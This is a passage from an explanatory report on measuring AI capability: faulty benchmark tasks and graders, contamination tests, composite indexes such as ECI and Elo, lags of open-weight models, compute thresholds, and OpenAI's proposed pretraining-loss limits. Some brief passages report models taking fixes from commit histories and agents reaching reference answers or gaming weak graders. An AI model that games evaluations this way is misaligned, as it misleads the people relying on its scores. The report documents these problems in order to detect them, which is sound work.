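### Faulty tasks and graders

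SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark with faulty tasks. Its 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI made the benchmark by cleaning up an older one, with three engineers independently reviewing each task. The company released it in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later.

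OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description explains a single bug, but the tests check for three.

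The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where faults are most likely. That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that failed all 82 tasks could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had risen slowly before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

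OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and panels of five engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Both groups reviewed only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

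The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, was suspiciously high. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were not broken, and another 9.4% had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, for a total of 75.3%. To reach the top score, even a perfect model would have needed about 5 more points from tasks that were misleading or demanded unstated details. Lucky guesses and copying could each explain some of those points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes.

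Private benchmarks have errors too, and fewer outsiders can notice them. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and all but twelve are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the institute addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Scores from May and July therefore come from different versions of the test, and comparing two models requires running both on the same version.

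Faults also appear to be common in other benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent judged that 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, and that another 15.1% had a minor one. Mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) had the lowest shares of major faults. The shares were about three times as high for professional work (38.4%), medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%), where tasks often need a more complicated set-up or more judgement from the grader. A wrong verdict on a tier can also have serious consequences in these areas.

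The auditing agent also makes mistakes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently proposed repairs for 21 faults. The agent, running on the slightly older Opus 4.6, found 14 of them, and 58.3% of its reports matched a known fault. On another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, it found 10 of 12 known faults, but only 40.7% of its reports matched. If those rates held across the survey, the true share of tasks with major faults would be roughly 13% to 22%. That is probably too low, because the lists of known faults are incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked some of the unmatched Terminal-Bench reports by hand, most were right.

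Evaluators do not have to repeat all this work. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, which sorts the benchmarks it has reviewed into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". Stewart (2026) presents it in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

Where no audit exists, Stanford AI Lab describes a low-effort way to find suspect questions. The evaluator makes a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Models that do well overall should also do better on each sound question, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right is worth checking. On the benchmark where the method worked best, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method uses several statistics that detect different faults, and no single one detects them all.

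Graders need a separate check. Some are too strict, such as one that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". Others give credit for work the model didn't do. In tests of agents, the reference answers or the scoring program sometimes sit where the agent can reach them, and some graders check only that a file exists, not that it works. Researchers who searched 13 widely used agent benchmarks for such weaknesses found them in all 13. An evaluator can catch the crudest cases by submitting an empty answer, which should score zero, and a correct answer in an unusual format, which should get full marks. Keeping the answers out of the model's reach also helps. Epoch blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the record of later changes to each project, because that record contains the human fix.

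### Contamination

Many benchmarks start with a high risk of contamination. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks in their review reused existing benchmarks or exams, some of which had been online for years. Several methods can test for contamination, and they differ in what they can prove.

A developer can search its training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and forum threads that discuss an answer. A match does not prove that the model learned anything from it. To estimate how much the overlap affects the score, the developer can compare the model's results on matched and unmatched questions, although the matched questions may also be more famous and easier. Outsiders can rarely run these checks on a closed model.

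Marker strings, often called canary strings, give outsiders a little more evidence about whether a model trained on a benchmark. Benchmark creators put a unique random string in every file so that model developers can filter out any document that contains it. Anyone can prompt a finished model to complete the string. If it does, the model has almost certainly trained on a file that contained the string, though perhaps not on the answers. If it does not, it may still have trained on copies that lack the string.

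Testing a model's memory of the tasks is more direct. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed code, including the line numbers. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

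These results prove that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. They do not show how many points the models gained, because OpenAI published examples instead of the share of tasks that each model had memorized. A model may also have memorized a fix that it could have written unaided. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is stronger evidence of a gain. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included both the setting and the software version that introduced it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if memorization explains most of them, it added about as much to GPT-5.2's score as six months of reported progress.

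An evaluator can roughly estimate how much prior exposure to the questions raised a model's score by comparing its results on tasks published before its training ended with its results on later ones. Annual exams such as AIME are convenient for this. Suppose a model gets 28 of 30 questions right on last year's exam, which it could have seen in training, and 24 on this year's, which it could not. This year's exam may simply be harder, so the evaluator also tests an older model whose training ended before either exam was published. If that model falls from 18 to 17, three of the newer model's four lost questions remain unexplained. Three questions out of 30 could still be luck, so a proper test would need several years of exams, as well as an accurate date for the end of training, which developers do not always publish.

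Rewording existing questions is quicker than waiting for new ones. The evaluator changes the names and numbers in a question, or the order of the options. A lower score on the reworded version suggests that the model relied on the exact wording. An unchanged score is less informative, because a model that learned the method from a leaked solution can still apply it. People should solve the new versions before the model is tested, since a careless change can make a question harder or unanswerable.

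The most informative method, and the most expensive, is to write a new test with the same subjects, format and difficulty as the public one. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Those results are too old to rule out contamination in any current model, but the design is still the best one to copy. The subjects have to match, or a lower score will be as hard to interpret as Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index. The new test also has to stay private, or it will leak too.

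One developer may have more access to a private benchmark than others. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a comparison between an OpenAI model and a rival model should use the problems that OpenAI has not seen.

Answers can also leak through search tools, because a model can look up during the test what it never saw in training. Scale AI removed HLE questions whose answers were easy to find on the web at the time, but the exam has now been public for almost two years. Anyone who gives a model web access has to block pages that discuss the exam's questions.

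### When a flawed benchmark still ranks models correctly

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has written a book on benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but has studied why they have still driven progress. One possible reason is that a benchmark with faulty tasks can still rank models correctly if those tasks lower every model's score equally.

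Suppose a share *e* of the tasks is faulty. Model A beats model B by *d* points on the sound tasks, and B beats A by *f* points on the faulty ones. A's lead in the overall score is then (1 − *e*)*d* − *ef*. If *f* is zero, A stays ahead by a smaller margin. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, as on SWE-Bench Pro, and A is 5 points better on the rest, B scores higher overall only if it beats A by at least 12 points on the faulty tasks.

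Whether that happens depends on why models pass or fail the faulty tasks. Sometimes a grader's quirks lower one model's score much more than the others'. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom until Stanford researchers corrected for faulty questions and grading, after which it ranked second from the top. Memorization can also favor some models over others. A model that has memorized the original fix can use the function name the hidden tests expect, while a more skilful model that has never seen the fix has to guess it. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on the tasks were more likely to pass for this reason. So contamination distorts scores most on a benchmark that also has faulty tasks, because a skilful model can't make up for not having seen the answer.

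The argument for using flawed benchmarks is strongest when the models are far apart, because a gap of 30 points on the sound tasks will survive almost any pattern of faults. But most tier claims concern models with similar scores, and faults can change their ranking. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, average performance rose by 9.9% and 9.6%, and some models changed rank. Even if the ranking is correct, no model can reach a fixed pass mark of 90% if faulty tasks keep every score below 84%.

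### Keeping, down-weighting or discarding a benchmark

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. An evaluator could use this information to judge whether a benchmark is reliable enough for the margin in the test specification, such as the 5 points that the legal department allowed, because faults that are harmless when measuring a large difference can obscure a small one.

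| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep | The reference model scores below the ceiling by more than the margin, the share of faulty tasks is smaller than the margin, and a serious search for leaks has found none. |
| Down-weight | Faults or leaks could hide a difference as large as the margin, but a score on a cleaned or fresh set of tasks is available. Use that score, and only to support a verdict that other tests also support. |
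| Discard | The reference model is within the margin of the ceiling, or faults or leaks could hide a difference as large as the margin and there is no better set of tasks. |

Suppose a vendor says that its new coding model is as good as a reference model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The new model scores 80%, and the buyer's margin is 5 points. The reference model is only 2.7 points below the 83.6% ceiling. At least 16.4% of the tasks are faulty, more than three times the margin, and models from three leading developers have memorised some of the answers. Removing the 82 known faulty tasks would not help much, because the remaining 418 are still public. If the reference model passed none of the 82, it must have passed nearly 97% of the rest, so the smaller set would be saturated too. The buyer should discard the benchmark and treat the 80% as no evidence for the claim.

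If the new model had scored 45%, the buyer could have used the same benchmark to reject the claim. The known faulty tasks could account for at most 16.4 points of the 35.9-point gap. Memorization or undiscovered faults would have to account for the other 19.5.

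## Placing models on one scale built from many tests

A benchmark separates models best in the middle of its score range, but new models now pass through that range in only months. Two models may also have no useful test in common, because evaluators ran the older one on benchmarks that are now saturated and the newer one on their replacements. Composite scales deal with both problems by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

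### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and some of its safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch owns the index. (Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.) The mathematics comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The method assumes that

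expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes as capability moves away from that point. On ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, the slope is 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, the slope is 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points.

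Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *a* directly, so Epoch estimates them all together from a table of scores with many missing entries. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale. Suppose, for example, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the easier one, model X scores 27% and model Y scores 50%, which puts Y 10 points above X. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, which puts Z 20 points above Y, and therefore 30 above X. The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y, the only model that took both tests. When so few models link two groups, one odd score can shift every model in one group relative to the other.

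The real fit also estimates the slopes and how noisy each benchmark is. It is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best guess. Epoch AI reports the average of that range as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

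Some of the intervals are wide. In Epoch AI's figures from summer 2026, Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, scored 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so it could have been well below GPT-5 or well above it. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 with a narrower interval, from 159.3 to 165.8.

A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling to get an ECI. Scores outside that range still count for models that qualify, but they carry little information. Epoch therefore can't place a new frontier model on the index until it has results from four benchmarks that the model hasn't saturated.

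### Reading the newest values

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026, as Stewart reports in Epoch's newsletter. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The formula gives the scores that two models at these levels should get on different benchmarks. In the table, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4. The third benchmark is hypothetical, with a difficulty halfway between the two models' scores of 169 and 174.

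| Benchmark | Model at 169 | Model at 174 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.5 points |
| WeirdML (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.08) | 86.9% | 90.8% | 3.9 points |
| Imaginary (difficulty 171.5, slope 0.21) | 37.2% | 62.8% | 25.7 points |

On ARC-AGI the gap is about two questions in 400, so a couple of faulty items could hide it. If each test consisted of independent right-or-wrong questions, each model would have to answer roughly 1,800 questions on the ARC-AGI curve for a 95% confidence interval around the gap to exclude zero. It would take about 500 on the WeirdML curve and about 30 on the imaginary benchmark. A steep slope helps only when the models' ability is near the benchmark's difficulty. To compare two strong models, an evaluator should therefore look first for a test that both fail about half the time.

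Any model's ECI can change without a change to the model, because Epoch AI refits the whole table whenever new results arrive. The move to the Bayesian method in November also changed the values of stronger models by about one point on average. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, but by November its value was 169. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166 by late October. A contract that required "an ECI of at least 168" would have excluded GPT-6 Astra at first and admitted it later. A safer requirement is "at least the ECI of model R", with both values taken from the same fit.

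The Bayesian version also lets Epoch state how likely one model is to be more capable than another. In November, Stewart gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The first figure is high enough for almost any decision, but the second leaves a 28% chance that Claude Opus 5.5 is the more capable model.

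Both figures refer to general capability, and a buyer may need something narrower. Epoch also calculates separate values for mathematics and software engineering. A value of 170 in mathematics means the model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra had 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The four-axis version of the index addresses the same problem by dividing capability differently.

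A model can also rank first on the index and still fail a fixed standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models top the ECI, but that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

### Scales built from head-to-head wins

Chess players have long had a scale of this kind. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

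chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The system raises a player's rating when they win more often than the formula predicts. Elo ratings are a rescaled form of the older Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength. A's odds of beating B are A's strength divided by B's. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent and adds about 120 points to their Elo rating.

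The ECI uses nearly the same mathematics, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, an essay on what scales of AI ability can measure. In the ECI, a benchmark question takes the place of the opponent, and a correct answer counts as a win. The main difference is that it also gives each benchmark a slope, because some tests separate strong from weak models more sharply than others.

Preference leaderboards apply the chess method to chat. On the best-known site, Arena, a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. With enough votes, each model gets a rating that predicts how often users will prefer it. These ratings measure preference directly, but they are weaker evidence of anything else, since a voter may reward a confident tone or a neat layout and often can't tell whether a difficult answer is right. The legal department from the earlier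 example would learn little from them about whether a model misses liability clauses.

The ratings can also mislead about which models people prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone.

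New votes after the release would average out that luck. But if the versions really differed, the developer would also have picked the one that best suited the voters' tastes, and more votes wouldn't correct for that. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models to suit voters' tastes.

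Arena has since built a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use paired votes. A Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), describes how it works. The site collects signals from real sessions, such as users' confirmations that a task is done, their complaints and corrections, and command errors. It then estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. These signals reflect useful work more closely than votes between two answers do, but users can still approve a wrong result.

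### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and the firm chooses the weights without estimating difficulty. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a model's score doesn't change when another model is released. The drawback is that going from 90% to 95% on a test adds as much to the average as going from 50% to 55%. In the ECI formula, the first gain corresponds to nearly four times as large a rise in capability as the second.

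The two approaches can give quite different comparisons of the same two models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index on 23 October, just before Artificial Analysis rebuilt it. Less than three weeks later, Epoch published its 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was the more capable model. Neither result is necessarily wrong, because the indexes combine different tests and weight them differently. The claim that GPT-6 Astra is "as good as Fable 5.1" can therefore be exactly true on one index and almost certainly understate its capability on the other.

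The order at the top also depends on the choice of tests. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx but second to Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kan and colleagues built GDPx around the fields where they think frontier models are most valuable, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

### Stating a tier as a lag

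Most readers can't interpret an index score of 337, but they can understand "three months behind the leader," which is how people often describe open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by taking an open model's score and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. The lag is the time since that day. Because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from one version to the next, Raschka used a companion scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, to compare models over time.

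Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were two to six months behind at release. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

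A lag can look more precise than it is. Epoch AI calculates that the leading ECI value has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so an error of 3 points in one model's value can move its lag by two and a half months. Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also roughly 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The scores of closed models rise in jumps on release dates that companies choose, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

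The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on the Cyber ECI, a version of the index for hacking and defence. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, about twice Raschka's figure.

The most obvious difference between the two figures is that they describe different models. Epoch published the cyber comparison in October, before Kimi's weights were available. Including Kimi might not have shortened the lag much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer can reduce one dangerous skill while keeping the model close to the leaders in everything else, and the model's score on an overall index will hardly change.

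The tests also differ, because the Cyber ECI includes many cyber benchmarks that are not in the general index. Epoch's own general figure was four months, so part of the difference remains when the same institute uses the same basic method. However, the general figure dates from the first half of the year. The cyber figure also depends on which tasks are used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Epoch's top open model, did about as well as the most cyber-capable models released four months before it.

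Public tests may overstate the capability of open models in particular. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. If so, three months is more likely to underestimate the lag than to overestimate it.

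Brundage and colleagues use the broadest definition of a frontier model, which includes any model no more than a year behind. The best open-weight models meet it by all of these measurements. A regulator who set the limit at six months on cybersecurity would get no clear answer, because the models would pass with the four-month lag AISI measured but fail or only just pass with Barry's six to seven months.

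### Order without distance

People also use these scales to measure the size of an advance. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. Lewis argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because the distances between models come from the statistician's assumptions.

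The first of those assumptions is the S-shaped curve. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same test. With the logistic curve that Epoch uses, the second jump on the scale is about 12% larger than the first. Statisticians also use a slightly different S-shaped curve, based on the bell curve, and with that one the second jump is about 5% smaller than the first. The models rank in the same order with both curves, but progress appears to speed up with the first curve and slow down with the second.

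Lewis considers the choice of curve the smaller problem, because another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The bigger problem for Lewis is that people write benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower band of ability with a steeper slope, scores on the newest tests would keep climbing as fast as before. The ECI calculation can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once it has been shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

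Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI value sped up by 90% in April 2024, and links this to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lewis notes that benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the same time. Reasoning models are best at these tasks, and benchmarks released since then have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the change of tests.

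Epoch looked for the same acceleration elsewhere and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis thinks the first two share the ECI's flaw because each joins older tests to newer and steeper ones, whereas WeirdML is a single test throughout. This pattern fits the objection well, but one benchmark is weak evidence, and Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Reasoning models may well have caused a real acceleration, but the index alone can't show how large it was.

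Rankings hold despite the objection. If someone stretched the ECI at the top and squeezed it at the bottom, GPT-6 Astra would still be above Fable 5.1, with the same 99% probability. A claim that a model has passed a threshold also holds if the threshold is the position of a known model, because it would move with the other scores. A lag still holds as a statement about dates, since it requires knowing only which score is higher and when each model came out. But a model that is six months behind isn't necessarily twice as far behind in ability as one that is three months behind.

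The scale cannot reliably show how large a jump is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, so the two steps look almost equal, but a different curve or set of benchmarks could make either one larger. Claims such as "twice the jump" and "faster than the trend" have the same weakness. So does the imaginary law discussed earlier, which makes a developer wait after a gain of 10 points on an agreed scale. Legislators could still adopt such a rule if they accepted that 10 points is a convention and might represent a different amount of real ability each time.

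The margin a buyer allows below a reference model is also a distance on the scale. A model 3 ECI points below GPT-6 Astra should score about 3 percentage points lower on WeirdML and 0.6 points lower on ARC-AGI, but no formula predicts how much worse it would do on the legal department's contracts. The department can use a composite scale to draw up a shortlist, but it has to set the margin in a unit whose practical effect it knows, such as the share of contracts reviewed correctly.

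## Training compute and pretraining loss as measures of a tier

A composite scale depends on the quality of its tests, and evaluators can run those tests only once a model exists. A regulator who wants safeguards in place before a dangerous model is finished needs an earlier signal, preferably one that doesn't rely on test questions, which can leak or become too easy. Training provides two possible signals, pretraining loss and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators already use compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss.

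### Compute thresholds

Engineers estimate pretraining compute at about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts.

That model would exceed the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

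In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, use the same threshold. SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model, so a model trained with less compute falls outside the definition however capable it is.

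Efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in just over two years. This is already a problem. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above that figure, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments and synthetic data. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would cover more of today's models, but efficiency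 gains would erode it in the same way.

California's law counts the operations spent on reinforcement learning, but each may add more or less ability than a pretraining operation, so models with equal totals can differ in ability. A training threshold also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored far higher at its maximum effort setting than at its low one, with the same training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around larger pretraining runs would work poorly once developers gained ability from longer reasoning instead.

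### What loss and perplexity measure

Loss comes closer to ability than compute does, because it measures what the training achieved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator looks up the one it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose it gives 0.25 to "really", 0.8 to "like" and 0.5 to "chocolate". The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which comes to 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69. The average, 0.77, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. In general, for *n* tokens,

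loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = exp(loss)

Here the perplexity is about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pretraining loss is some evidence of ability because predicting text well often requires understanding it. Predicting the next line of a program, for example, requires working out what the program is for. Each token also serves as a test question that nobody had to write or grade, which avoids errors from a faulty answer key.

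### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He regards most of what developers do as harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. On this view, a falling loss signals new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them.

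OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation with that model's developers, records that they considered the internal codebase their best held-out test because they knew it had not leaked. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models had begun to resolve open mathematical problems by the time it fell to about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

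Most of the recent fall in loss came quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration could come from how loss was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test sample is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for it. The token change came too early to explain an acceleration in 2026, but it could distort the slow part of the curve.

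Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At that loss, a model gives the correct token a typical probability of about one half, a value with no special meaning for safety. At the recent rate, OpenAI would need about two and a half months to lower its loss from 0.732 to 0.70.

This motivates the proposal for "common limits", which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

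Eight days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman included the idea in a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. It also proposes that developers provide evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

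So the proposal has a scale but lacks most of the other entries the legal department had to write down, including the pass mark. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the post as it stands, but Pachocki asks for an industry standard with a specific first limit, and OpenAI staff said they had not yet made a specific proposal.

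Pachocki also names weaknesses in the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: loss is hard to compare across laboratories, it is far removed from any test people could act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and its floor is unknown. Loss has a floor, or lowest possible value, because no model can predict everything. For example, a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason. On OpenAI's code, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 would remove 18% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, and nearly half if it were 0.70.

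### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan finds loss useful for research and for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

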